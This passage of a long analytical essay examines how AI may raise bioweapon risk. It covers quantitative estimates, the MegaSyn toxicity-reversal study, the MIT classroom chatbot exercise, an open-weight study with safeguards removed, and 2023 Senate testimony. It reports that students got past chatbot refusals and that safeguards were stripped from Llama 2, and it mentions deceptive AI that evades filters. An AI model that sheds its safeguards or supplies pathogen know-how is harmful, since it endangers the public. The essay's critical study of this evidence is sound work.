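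If one did, and nobody took precautions, the number of capable people would rise elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic would rise only sevenfold, from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent, because most of the newcomers lack PhDs and Righetti assumes that people without PhDs are less likely to attempt an attack. His central assumptions imply that PhDs account for about 70 percent of the risk before the advance, despite being about an eighth of the capable people. After the advance, the science and engineering graduates account for more than 60 percent of the risk.

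He acknowledges that the evidence on intent is poor. Nearly all his interviewees agreed that wanting to start an epidemic is exceptionally rare. A contagious disease would kill the attacker's own side, and bombs are easier. But doomsday cults may want everyone dead, and a person acting alone has fewer allies to protect.

Another argument is that newcomers would be more likely to attempt an attack. The formula obscures this because it starts with the number of capable people and accounts for their intentions only afterwards. Esvelt thinks that a modern equivalent of Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who killed people with mail bombs, would probably seek training in virology. Such a person would intend to kill before having the skills to do it. AI would matter most to people who already want to kill on a huge scale but would never spend years on a degree, and they could be far more dangerous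 than an average graduate.

A lack of persistence would limit how much such people gain from AI. Righetti estimates that about a third of the would-be attackers willing to spend a month on the project would last three months, and only 8 percent would last a year. An AI system that enabled a determined novice to succeed after a year would help very few of them. To raise the overall success rate by much, it would have to work quickly enough for people who give up after a few months.

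His ranges are wide. The 90 percent interval for the yearly chance runs from 0.02 to 1.4 percent before the advance and from 0.15 to 13 percent after it. Expected deaths rise from about 2,000 a year to 14,000, but the second figure could be anywhere from 1,200 to 305,000. Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, reviewed the model and entered their own numbers. Their median estimate of the chance rose from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. GovAI's web summary of the report gives those two percentages as its conclusion, so people who quote Righetti may disagree about what he found.

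### Surveys of forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then revised their estimates assuming various advances in AI.

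According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the median expert put the chance at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if an AI system matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments. Most of those surveyed did not expect an AI system to do this until after 2030. By April 2025, the institute and SecureBio, an organization that Esvelt co-founded, had found that OpenAI's o3 model could already match the best team.

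Taken literally, this means the experts should have put the risk at about 1.5 percent from then on, but a later survey suggests that forecasters did not. Months after the o3 result, the institute asked 77 forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists a very similar question, and the median was again 0.3 percent (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The comparison is rough because the two groups were not the same, but the experts in the first survey may have pictured a much more capable AI system than the one that passed the test.

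In the first survey, the median expert put the risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 1.5 percent if AI passed a test. This also looks odd, because widespread practical ability seems much more alarming than a test result. The direction of these forecasts is probably more reliable than the exact numbers.

The experts were more optimistic about prevention than the *Overview*'s premise about attack and defense would suggest. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25 percent if half of non-experts could make influenza. It fell to 0.4 percent, close to its original level, if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards, open weights were banned for the most advanced models, and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

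Parry and colleagues asked how risk depends on skill. Their respondents first predicted the results of a laboratory trial with novices. After learning that AI had helped less than they expected, those who took part again lowered their median estimate of the risk from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They then imagined a future trial in which 25 percent of novices with AI succeeded, compared with 5 percent of those without it. This fivefold difference in success rate only doubled the median estimate, to 0.7 percent.

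That is evidence against simple proportionality, although the respondents were answering a slightly different question from the one Hendrycks and colleagues raise. "Human-caused" here includes laboratory accidents, and better-equipped novices would not make a professional laboratory more likely to leak. The respondents also disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the initial risk at 0.005 percent or less and another quarter at 1 percent or more, a 200-fold gap.

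### Deaths from open-weight models

The forum essay gives the highest death toll. It estimates that releasing the weights of a model able to help amateurs significantly with bioweapons would kill about 100,000 more people a year in expectation than if only closed models with good safeguards had this ability. This figure averages the deaths from a rare catastrophe over many quiet years.

The essay bases its estimate on COVID-19, which killed around 30 million people, and says such a model would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". But 0.1 percent of 30 million is 30,000, so reaching 100,000 takes either an added chance of about 0.33 percent or a deadlier pandemic. The essay notes that a few extreme outcomes dominate the average, which could account for the difference, but it does not show that calculation.

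It describes the estimate as quite uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many even slightly competent bioterrorists there are. One well-publicized attack might also inspire others, as mass shootings do. In that case q would not be a fixed number, and a formula that treats each attacker separately would understate the risk. One commenter thought 0.1 percent was too low. Another objected that terrorists already have many easier ways to kill large numbers of people and do not use them. The reply was that a few attempts would be enough to justify such a low probability.

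The essay does not recommend campaigning against the release of such models. It puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 30 percent and argues that open weights help outside researchers reduce that risk, a benefit that probably outweighs the deaths they could cause.

### How the estimates compare

| Estimate | Event | Yearly chance before | Yearly chance after | Advance in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
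| Righetti | Lone attacker starts an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 | 0.15% | About 1% | Another 10% of science and engineering graduates can make a virus, with help in planning |
| Williams and colleagues | Human-caused epidemic kills over 100,000 | 0.3% | 1.5% | AI matches the top team of virologists on a test |
| Parry and colleagues | Human-caused outbreak kills at least 100,000 or does $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% | 0.7% | Novices with AI succeed five times as often in the laboratory |
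| Forum essay | Pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 | Not given | Adds somewhat more than 0.1 points | Open-weight model significantly helps amateurs |

The estimates agree more closely than their methods would suggest, but they are not independent. Righetti co-wrote the first survey and used its data in his model, and Williams worked on both surveys. The forum essay says its figure is similar to those of experts in the field.

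All of them find that AI could make a deadly epidemic more likely, and three estimate a twofold to sevenfold increase. That would be serious, but it is smaller than the "orders of magnitude" in the *Overview*. Only one of Righetti's scenarios gives a larger increase. If AI also helped attackers find a virus capable of causing an epidemic, he estimates that expected deaths would reach 50,000 a year, about 25 times his starting figure, with a range from 3,000 to 984,000. The largest increase therefore comes when AI supplies the knowledge that Esvelt said was missing, as well as training more people.

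## Two studies that became standard anecdotes

The *Overview* supports its argument about numbers with two demonstrations. In the first, from 2022, a drug company's software generated designs for 40,000 toxic molecules in less than six hours. In the second, from 2023, students with no scientific training spent an hour getting answers from chatbots about how someone might cause a pandemic. Journalists, think tanks and textbook authors have since repeated both stories many times, often together and often without the original qualifications.

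### The drug-discovery software

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company in North Carolina, looks for drugs for rare and infectious diseases. In 2020 a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited it to speak about how someone might misuse its kind of AI, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. "The thought had never previously struck us," the researchers later wrote, in a passage that appears in King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, decided to test how their AI could be misused. They and two co-authors, Filippa Lentzos of King's and Cédric Invernizzi, published the result as a peer-reviewed commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

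The company's program, MegaSyn, generates molecules, scores them and uses the scores to decide where to search next. Normally a molecule loses points for predicted toxicity. Urbina and Ekins made it earn points instead, and asked for substances similar to VX, a nerve agent that can kill in an amount the size of a few grains of salt. They left the program running overnight on a 2015 Mac.

The program produced 40,000 candidates in less than six hours. They included VX, other known chemical weapons and many new molecules, a good number of which the program rated as more toxic than VX. Nobody had given it the structure of VX, so VX's presence in the results is some evidence that the search was working.

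The researchers, uneasy about having run the program at all, then stopped. They did not narrow the list by computer, and they did not make or test any of the molecules. The toxicity of the new ones is therefore only a prediction. It may be a good one, but nobody can tell how many of the 40,000 would be poisonous, stable or possible to make.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programs had shown "time and again" that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. She thought it premature to regulate such software before anyone had shown that it made weapons easier to develop. Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher at Johns Hopkins University, replied in effect that generating so many dangerous candidates so quickly could still speed up the process. They disagree about which stage of making a weapon is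 slow. If finding a molecule is the slow stage, the software matters a great deal. Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway suggests that finding one is not the slow stage, at least for terrorists, because the cult used a nerve agent that chemists had known for decades.

The study also has little to do with pandemics, since toxic molecules are not contagious, or with novices using chatbots. MegaSyn is a specialized program, and the people who redirected it had built it and had already used it to look for medicines that act on the same target in the body as VX.

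Urbina and his colleagues did show that a safety check in a design program can work just as well in reverse, that reversing it took their company very little effort, and that experienced people in the field had never considered the possibility. In keeping with those findings, they recommended better ethical training for science students, more control over who can use published models, and a hotline for reporting anyone designing toxic molecules for the wrong reasons. Three of the four authors later wrote about biology in *There’s a ‘ChatGPT’ for biology. What could go wrong?* (Ekins, Lentzos and colleagues, 2023), where they warn about programs that design proteins and treat them as a separate subject that gets less attention than chatbots.

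### The classroom exercise

The second study came from "Safeguarding the Future", a course at MIT. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) reported what happened when three groups of three or four people questioned chatbots for an hour. ("Dual-use" means useful for both good and harm.) The participants were students and instructors without graduate-level training in the sciences. Each group had one computer with access to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and several open-source models.

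At the end of the hour, the groups reported that the chatbots had named four potential pandemic pathogens, outlined how scientists obtain such viruses, and pointed to published laboratory methods. Some chatbots refused certain questions, but two groups got past the refusals with tricks already circulating online, and the third never encountered a refusal.

Soice and colleagues acknowledge in the paper's last section that the work was "a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments". They kept no detailed records of the prompts, and nobody did any laboratory work. The students had heard experts talk about deliberate pandemics, so they had a better idea of what to ask than most beginners would. No group worked with only a search engine for comparison, and the students could use search engines on their own devices, so it is hard to tell which findings came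 from the chatbots.

According to the paper, however, chatbots "cannot yet walk non-experts through the process of reliably causing new pandemics". None of the four viruses was especially likely to cause one, and for one virus the chatbots missed an essential requirement. Soice and colleagues blamed the failure less on the chatbots than on the lack of public knowledge about which viruses could start a pandemic. Esvelt, who conceived the exercise and drafted the paper, had described the same gap in 2021 and 2022. The researchers also used this gap to justify publication, reasoning that revealing the weakness was a tolerable risk because the viruses probably would not cause a pandemic if released.

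The opening of the paper is much more alarming than the end. According to its summary, AI threatens to allow people without laboratory training to "identify, acquire, and release" viruses that scientists regard as pandemic threats. An hour of questions provides evidence about whether they could identify such viruses, slight evidence about whether they could acquire them, and none about whether they could release them. The abstract includes an important condition, that chatbots will make pandemic agents widely accessible "as soon as they are credibly identified", but few people mention it when they repeat the story.

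The exercise is much better evidence about safeguards. If a dozen amateurs can get past a chatbot's refusals in an hour, the company has failed to train it to refuse dangerous questions, and showing this doesn't require a comparison group. This supports the paper's recommendation that outside experts test new models before release. It gives less support to the recommendation that developers remove selected biology papers from their training data, which would achieve little if people could find the same papers with a search engine.

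### What changed in the retelling

Both stories started to change almost at once. Within days of the commentary's publication, the newsletter Tech Brew (2022) told readers that drug-discovery algorithms could "easily be inverted to develop bioweapons", though the commentary was about toxic chemicals. Scientific American, in an otherwise careful account, also asked whether the software could lead to "an actual biological weapon". King's College London, a co-author's university, noted that nobody had made any of the molecules, but described "40,000 molecules that were highly toxic", as if someone had tested them. Later that year Patja, Sewell and colleagues (2022) introduced *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use*, a podcast interview with two of the researchers, by saying that the model could design "thousands of new biochemical weapons". Apart from the newsletter,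 these sources were all well placed to describe the work accurately.

The MIT exercise became better known, because it appeared about six months after ChatGPT and involved a product that millions of people were using. Axios' *Another AI threat* (2023) covered both studies. It described the participants as undergraduates, though the paper does not. The exercise excluded people with graduate training in science, which would have had little point in a class of undergraduates. Axios also reported that the chatbots had supplied information "not commonly known among experts", but Soice and colleagues described the laboratory methods as "the same ones that an expert would identify". MIT News, the university's own news office, repeated both details in a summary of the Axios article.

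Business Insider's *AI chatbots helped college students come up with new pandemic pathogens* (2023) appeared a day after the Axios story and cited it. The students had not come up with anything new, since all four viruses were already in the scientific literature. The Decoder's *Chatbots allow people with no lab training to create pandemic viruses* also misstates what happened in its headline, and its opening line attributes a "field study" to "Cambridge and Harvard Universities", presumably because MIT is in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The rest of the article is fairly accurate.

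The version that most influenced policy was probably a news story in the journal *Science*. MIT News quotes its central claim, that AI could help someone with no science background "design and order a virus capable of unleashing a pandemic". Lentzos and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a "slew of reports" followed the story and helped bring the subject to the attention of policymakers at the highest levels. Although their article criticizes hype and Lentzos had co-written the 2022 commentary, it also gets the exercise wrong by calling it a "thought experiment" with undergraduates. This makes the evidence sound weaker than it was, because the students did question real chatbots.

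Policy documents also used the exercise. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), a GovAI paper on whether developers should publish the weights of their most powerful models, cited it twice.

The table sets the original findings beside some of the retellings.

| Retelling | Original | Retold as | What dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2022 study** | | | |
| Tech Brew | A program proposed toxic chemicals | "easily be inverted to develop bioweapons" | The subject was chemistry |
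| Patja and colleagues | New molecules "predicted to be more toxic than VX" | "thousands of new biochemical weapons" | The toxicity was a prediction, and nobody made a weapon |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Two experts reversed the scoring and chose a nerve agent as the model | "40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents entirely on its own" | The experts' choice of target |
| Axios | The program generated 40,000 designs | "create 40,000 chemical weapons and toxic compounds overnight" | A design is not a substance |
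| Grey and Segerie | As above, "predicted" | "some more deadly than known chemical weapons" | Nobody tested the new molecules |
| **2023 exercise** | | | |
| *Science*, as quoted in MIT News | None of the viruses "is especially likely to cause a deliberate pandemic" | "a virus capable of unleashing a pandemic" | The doubt about all four viruses |
| Business Insider | "four potential pandemic pathogens" | "new pandemic pathogens" | Scientists already knew all four |
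| Hendrycks and colleagues | The students "did not have time" to go through a procedure with a chatbot | "step-by-step instructions" | The chatbots mostly pointed to published methods |
| GovAI's policy paper | An exercise with no search-only group | Evidence that AI could reduce the expertise needed for dangerous research | The missing comparison |

Some of these changes are small. Hendrycks and colleagues kept the word "candidate" and wrote that the new molecules "may be" deadlier than known agents, which fairly describes a prediction. In the next lines they go further, saying that similar methods could produce deadlier and more transmissible pathogens. That may be true, but the 2022 study is not evidence for it, because predicting whether a small molecule is toxic is a different problem from predicting how a virus will spread among people.

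Grey and Segerie retold both studies in 2025 under a heading that says empirical studies "demonstrate" biological risks from AI. They quote a sentence about the MIT students that does not appear in the paper, which suggests that they took it from someone else's summary. Unlike most earlier writers, however, they explain in a footnote that the students had heard experts discuss the subject and that an attacker would still need laboratory skills, although they add a detail about the students' methods that is also not in the paper. In the main text, they report that, as of late 2024, studies comparing AI with ordinary internet access had found no meaningful increase in risk, but they warn against assuming that this would remain true of later models.

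The most careful account of the exercise came from the news site Science|Business, which reported in 2023 that the chatbots had missed key steps and that some of the viruses might not cause mass disease today. It quoted a skeptic from the Federation of American Scientists, who said laboratory skills take years to learn, and an Oxford researcher, Oliver Crook, who worried more about trained scientists moving into unfamiliar fields than about high school students. Axios noted that designing a virus on a screen is different from making it in a laboratory and releasing it. Careful readers could therefore find the caveats in the coverage, even in a short article.

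### Following the footnotes

In the autumn of 2023, a critic on an online forum checked every citation about biological risk in GovAI's policy paper. The critic was looking for evidence that language models give people information they could not easily get elsewhere, and that a lack of such information is what prevents people from making biological weapons. The second claim is easy to overlook. Physics textbooks explain how atomic bombs work, but governments can control uranium instead of the textbooks because the hard part is getting the material.

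The citations fell into three groups. Some were background about what AI can do in science, such as papers in which researchers gave GPT-4 specialized chemistry tools but did not measure what the model added to them. Others were statements by OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts for more than 150 hours and concluded that models without safeguards could help an attacker work faster than with the internet alone, but it published only the conclusion. The critic counted this as some evidence, and the best in the set, but objected that nobody outside the company could check it.

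The last group contained only two research papers. One was an overview by Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, which contained no experiments and described the risks as largely speculative. The other was the MIT exercise. Sandbrink's overview also cited the exercise, as did a statement from a biosecurity meeting elsewhere in GovAI's references. The critic concluded that the policy paper badly misrepresented the state of the evidence, and that the whole group of citations rested on one uncontrolled experiment and some private data.

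One of the policy paper's co-authors was among those who replied, and the strongest objection was that the critic had misread the claim. A footnote in the paper says that its authors did not consider existing models too risky to release. They wanted developers to assess future models and withhold any whose dangers outweighed their benefits, so evidence that the models of 2023 were harmless would not refute them. The critic accepted part of this but answered that the paper discussed future models when it described the danger and present ones when it recommended what governments should start doing. The complaint has some force, since a reader who checks a footnote about what future AI could do and finds an experiment with GPT-4 will naturally take it as evidence about the present.

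A more difficult objection came from an employee of SecureBio, Esvelt's biosecurity organization. The employee agreed that none of the cited papers showed that current models increased the risk, but said that people who work on biological threats often have evidence they think would be dangerous to publish, so their public papers may understate what they know. That is plausible, but outsiders cannot tell whether an expert's undisclosed evidence is as alarming as the expert believes. The employee also raised the possibility that experts misjudge such evidence. The critic replied that anyone who asks for a law on the basis of undisclosed evidence has to be especially rigorous in the part of the case that is public.

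The critic also pointed out that a single foundation, Open Philanthropy, had funded GovAI, the Center for AI Safety, SecureBio and several of the other organizations involved, and suggested that it might have paid for the conclusion it wanted. This is the weakest part of the critique, because Open Philanthropy had also funded the institute whose researcher argued that knowledge is not the main obstacle to making biological weapons, and a commenter at another grantee could recall only one project that the foundation had asked for. Shared funding can explain why these people are interested in the same questions without implying that the foundation paid for particular conclusions.

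### The open-weight study and its authors' reply

While the critic was writing, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, including Soice and Esvelt from the first study, published a second experiment, *Will Releasing the Weights of Future Large Language Models Grant Widespread Access* (2023). Researchers still cite it, for instance in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026).

The participants this time had college- to graduate-level knowledge of biology. They used two versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, to try to find out how to obtain a virus that had caused a past pandemic. One was the ordinary version with its safeguards. The researchers had removed the safeguards from the other and trained it further on virology papers. With the second version, participants gathered several of the necessary pieces of information but not all. The researchers had found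 every piece in published work.

In this experiment, too, nobody tried the task with only a search engine, so we can't tell whether the participants learned more than they would have learned online. The experiment shows that the safeguards on an open-weight model can be removed, and that a model without them will discuss the subject. Because the participants already knew some biology, the results provide little evidence about complete novices.

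The additional training made the result harder to interpret. If a model repeats what it has read in virology papers, the papers may be the real source of the danger. In a revised version posted in November 2023, the researchers wrote that the training had made no real difference and that the model behaved much like one without safeguards. The critic complained that they reported no comparison of the two models to support this. If the revision is right, it is awkward for both sides, because the model had already learned what it knew from general training, but a few specialized papers were not enough to make it more dangerous.

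One of the researchers replied on the forum in a personal capacity. He or she conceded that a group using only a search engine would have made the study stronger, and restated the concern as one about future models, which was consistent with the paper's title. The critic had also written as though the researchers wanted governments to ban open weights. A commenter pointed out that they had proposed a milder policy, under which companies that released a model's weights would be liable for any catastrophe it caused and would have to carry insurance.

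The argument about future models is worth taking seriously, but the experiment adds little to it. The critic imagined a world in which nobody invented good internet search until 2020. Researchers could run the same study on the first search engine, find that it led people to alarming papers, and warn that later search engines would be worse. Most people would not see that as a reason to ban search. The best response came from a commenter who compared writing software with and without AI. Someone could spend hours learning online how to build a website, or could ask a chatbot to build it. If biology went the same way, a chatbot would be far more useful than a library, even though all its information was in the library. Controlled studies, which came later, are needed to find out whether biology will go the same way.

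### When one study looks like many

GovAI's paper has several footnotes on biological risk, and a reader might reasonably have assumed that each was a separate reason to worry. An example with invented numbers shows the effect of that mistake. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 20 percent chance of being true, or odds of one to four, and a good study would double the odds. One study would raise them to one to two, or 33 percent. Five independent studies would multiply them by 32, to eight to one, or 89 percent. Five papers that all cite the same study should leave the reader at 33 percent, but a reader who doesn't follow the footnotes may end up near 89.

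Even the first doubling is too large for the claim that chatbots help more than a search engine does. The students would probably have reported much the same findings whether the claim was true or false, and a result that is equally likely either way does not change the odds. The open-weight study has the same problem, so adding it does not strengthen the claim.

The *Overview* has a less obvious version of the problem. Its figure of 30,000 people and its omicron example both come from Esvelt, who also conceived the exercise it cites as evidence of what chatbots can tell a would-be attacker. Hendrycks and colleagues give a reference each time, but a general reader would not learn from the text that three of the main supports for their bioterrorism argument come from the same scientist.

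## What Congress and the White House were told in 2023 and 2024

Anthropic published only the conclusion of its tests with biosecurity experts, but its chief executive described the tests to senators under oath in July 2023. His testimony became the best-known official warning about AI and biological weapons. Others had already raised the subject in Washington that year, at first mostly in passing.

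### Before the July hearing

Jason Matheny, the president of RAND, spoke to three congressional committees between February and April 2023. He had earlier worked at the White House and run a research agency for the intelligence services. In his first appearance, on February 28, he presented synthetic biology and AI as two threats to national security (*RAND President and CEO Presenting to House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*, Matheny, 2023).

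Matheny (2023), in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, his March 8 testimony to the Senate's homeland security committee, lists "the design of advanced biological weapons" as the last of three grave uses of AI, after cyber weapons and disinformation. He returns to biology only in the last of his eight recommendations, where he asks for more spending on biodefense because AI might help design pathogens "much more destructive than those found in nature". His footnotes give sources on China's AI strategy and on military AI, but none for this claim.

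The senators raised other subjects. According to the official record, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the chairman opened with biased algorithms, deepfakes, competition with China and jobs. A Republican senator then complained that the committee had refused to hear the psychologist Jordan Peterson by video, and said that no Republicans would attend.

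Six weeks later, Matheny put more emphasis on biology. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), his remarks to an armed services subcommittee, he said the use of AI to develop new cyber weapons and bioweapons "keeps me up at night." He thought the most likely scenario involved models stolen from the United States or built with American technology. His warning was about capable adversaries and deadlier weapons, and did not include novices using chatbots.

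Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, went to the White House that spring to brief officials on how AI could teach people to make dangerous viruses. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024), he carried a small black box holding a dozen test tubes. A chatbot had given him the recipe for the ingredients inside, which could have caused a pandemic "if assembled correctly".

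The dispute about novices is largely over those three words. Casagrande had the training to tell a good recipe from a bad one, so his box of test tubes, though it impressed officials, cannot show what someone without that training would have managed. The demonstration does suggest that a chatbot's answers in early 2023 were good enough to worry a specialist, a more modest but still notable finding.

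### Amodei's testimony

The hearing on July 25 was the second of six on AI oversight held by a Senate Judiciary subcommittee under Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, the senior Republican. The witnesses were Dario Amodei, an executive at Anthropic, and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. No biologists or representatives of AI-safety nonprofits testified.

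*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (Amodei, 2023) sorts AI risks into three periods. Short-term risks, such as bias, privacy and misinformation, were already present or about to be. Medium-term risks would arrive in two to three years, when AI systems might be good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse them for "large-scale destruction, particularly in the domain of biology". Long-term risks would come from increasingly autonomous systems and could, at the extreme, threaten humanity as a whole. Amodei asked the senators to concentrate on the medium-term risks.

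His evidence was a six-month study that Anthropic had carried out with biosecurity experts. He wrote that some steps in causing biological harm depend on knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic and the experts tested whether AI systems could supply it. The systems could fill in some of the steps, "but incompletely and unreliably", which he called the first signs of risk. He extrapolated that, without suitable safeguards, there was "a substantial risk" that AI would supply "all the missing pieces" in two to three years.

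Amodei's finding is more cautious than its reputation suggests. It concerns what models know and does not measure what novices can do with them. But he was still making a claim about marginal risk, that a chatbot already offered something a search engine did not. The MIT classroom exercise could not support that claim.

#### The extrapolation

Amodei based his forecast of such rapid change on three trends. He treated the power of an AI system as roughly the product of the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips, and the effectiveness of the algorithms. By his figures, the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and the algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year.

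Multiplied together, these give growth of about 6 to 20 times a year. The slow rate makes a system about 32 times as powerful after two years, and the fast rate makes it 8,000 times as powerful after three. Even the slow rate supports his advice that Congress should write policy for the models of 2025 or 2026 instead of those that existed when he gave it.

The calculation gives less support to the forecast about biology, because it measures what goes into a model and doesn't show how many more steps a 32-fold increase would let a model complete. More powerful models would probably supply the missing steps eventually if those steps required only knowledge and reasoning, but if some depended on tacit knowledge, a novice could remain stuck even with a far more powerful model. Amodei called the extrapolation "straightforward", which is true of the trend in computing but not of the link between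 computing and weapons.

#### The private briefings

Amodei described the study only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered a private briefing to any senator who wanted more. Anthropic had already briefed officials and private research institutes, and he said all of them "found our results disquieting". Casagrande's White House briefing may have been part of the same effort, in which case officials impressed by both accounts had heard about the same tests twice.

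Anthropic had a good reason for discretion, because a full account of which steps a chatbot can fill in would help an attacker. But without revealing the model's answers, it could have said how many experts took part, how often the model was right, and how they established that something was not available online. Without this information, senators could not tell whether "some of these steps" meant two steps out of fifty or forty out of fifty. The officials' reaction was weak evidence that the findings were correct, since a briefing can be disquieting even if its conclusions are wrong.

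Late in the hearing, Blumenthal contrasted Anthropic's use of leading experts with a company that, he believed, had used graduate students for the same task. Amodei declined to criticize other companies, but said that in biology the key was "to have world experts and to zero in on a few things". Experts are well suited to finding out what information a model can provide, because they ask good questions and notice mistakes. A beginner can do neither, so testing by experts is poorly suited to measuring how much the model would help one. The study is therefore better evidence of the most a user could get from the model than of what an untrained terrorist would get.

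#### Nearer risks as practice

Amodei gave two reasons for choosing biology. In his spoken remarks, he said the medium-term risks had "an alarming combination of imminence and severity". In his written testimony, he described long-term risks as at least potentially real, but too abstract and distant for policymakers to deal with easily. He suggested that policymakers start with nearer risks, which could "serve as practice" for the distant ones.

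Amodei made a similar point aloud when Hawley asked what Congress should do first. He recommended a system of testing and auditing, which he called "a scaffolding on which we can build lots of different concerns". A government that began by testing for one danger could later test for many others, including AI systems that copy themselves without permission.

This is a reasonable way to build institutions. An agency that tests models for biological knowledge has to hire specialists, gain access to unreleased models and decide what counts as failing, and it would need to do the same to test for loss of control. Protecting models from theft helps against both dangers. But a filter that stops a chatbot from answering questions about viruses does little to contain a system that deceives its testers, because the filter is designed for a model that cooperates with its developer.

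Someone who believes that rules about bioweapons will prepare governments for a greater danger has a reason to emphasize bioweapons beyond the risk they pose, which affects how a listener should take the warning. The warning can still be sincere, and Amodei did call the biological risk a grave threat to national security. He also explained his reasoning in a public document, but a senator who heard only his opening remarks would not have known that reasoning.

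Commercial motives are harder to judge. Anthropic would have had to meet the standards Amodei proposed, and he wrote that they might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development" and that this could be necessary. But strict tests and controls on releasing models tend to benefit a well-funded company that keeps its models closed. Neither point settles whether the forecast was sound.

### How the forecast changed in one afternoon

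Amodei read a shortened version of his testimony to the subcommittee, then returned to the subject several times under questioning. The official transcript, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows his wording becoming firmer. He had written that the missing pieces would widen the range of people "with the technical capability" to mount a large attack, but in his opening remarks he said they would enable many more people to carry one out. He also left out the condition about safeguards, although he then described the protections in Anthropic's models.

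| Version | The claim | When | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written testimony | "a substantial risk" that AI fills in all the missing pieces | 2 to 3 years | If safeguards are not in place |
| Opening remarks | The same, "enabling many more actors to carry out" attacks | 2 to 3 years | None stated |
| Answer to Blumenthal | Biological risks "are likely to come" | 2 to 3 years | None stated |
| Answer to Hawley | "a really bad time" | 2025 or 2026, with "some chance of 2024" | If nothing restrains AI systems |
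| The Washington Times | AI tools "will fuel the proliferation of bioweapons" | "not-too-distant future" | None in the opening sentence |
| Akin Gump | "the possibility" that AI makes biological weapons easier to produce | "longer-term" | None stated |

People speak less carefully than they write, and Amodei restored the condition in his answer to Hawley. Still, the differences are large. A "substantial risk" might mean one chance in five, whereas "likely" normally means more than one in two, and 2024 was only five months away.

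Later accounts made their own changes to Amodei's warning. The Washington Times (2023) presented a risk as a prediction. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) kept his three time periods and the word "possibility", but its headline suggests weapons run by AI. The law firm Akin Gump's *Senate Judiciary Committee Continues Series of AI Hearings* (2023) moved biological weapons into the longer term, which removed the urgency that had been Amodei's main point. *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023), from the lobbying group the Center for AI Policy, praised the participants for discussing "existential risks from AI", a term Amodei had reserved for the long-term risks.

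### The two professors and the senators

Russell and Bengio also wrote about biology, relying on the two standard anecdotes. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) first discusses bias, manipulation, disinformation and jobs. He then presents biosecurity as one of the new risks appearing almost weekly, citing the drug-discovery study and quoting at length from the MIT exercise.

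An ellipsis in his quotation from the drug-discovery study changes the result. In his shortened version, the software generated 40,000 molecules that "were predicted to be more toxic" than known chemical warfare agents. But the 40,000 included VX and other known agents, so they cannot all have been more toxic than the known ones.

Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, puts deliberate misuse first among three ways AI could do great harm, ahead of unintended harm and loss of control. He also cites both studies. He writes that non-experts in the MIT exercise coaxed GPT-4 into giving advice on how "to design pandemic-grade pathogens", although the students did not design anything.

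Neither Russell nor Bengio said much about biological weapons in person. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records Russell mentioning them once in his opening remarks, as an example of behavior that should lead to a product recall. Bengio spent his opening mainly on loss of control and what governments should do about it. Asked about countermeasures to dangerous AI, he said that superhuman systems could be a few years or a couple of decades away, because research is "impossible to predict". When discussing open models, he warned that as they became more capable, bad actors would not need much expertise in bioweapons to use the models.

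Blumenthal was the senator most interested in biology, and he tended to merge misuse with loss of control. He said the people he met in Connecticut were gripped by the image of a machine "out of control" that might create "pandemic-grade viruses". He told the witnesses that several of them had put the worst biological dangers two years away and that the time "may be shorter", though Amodei had written two to three years. Later he imagined a superhuman AI that would develop a pandemic virus "on its own". In reply, Amodei separated the two risks, saying he expected the biological ones in two to three years and truly autonomous systems some time after that.

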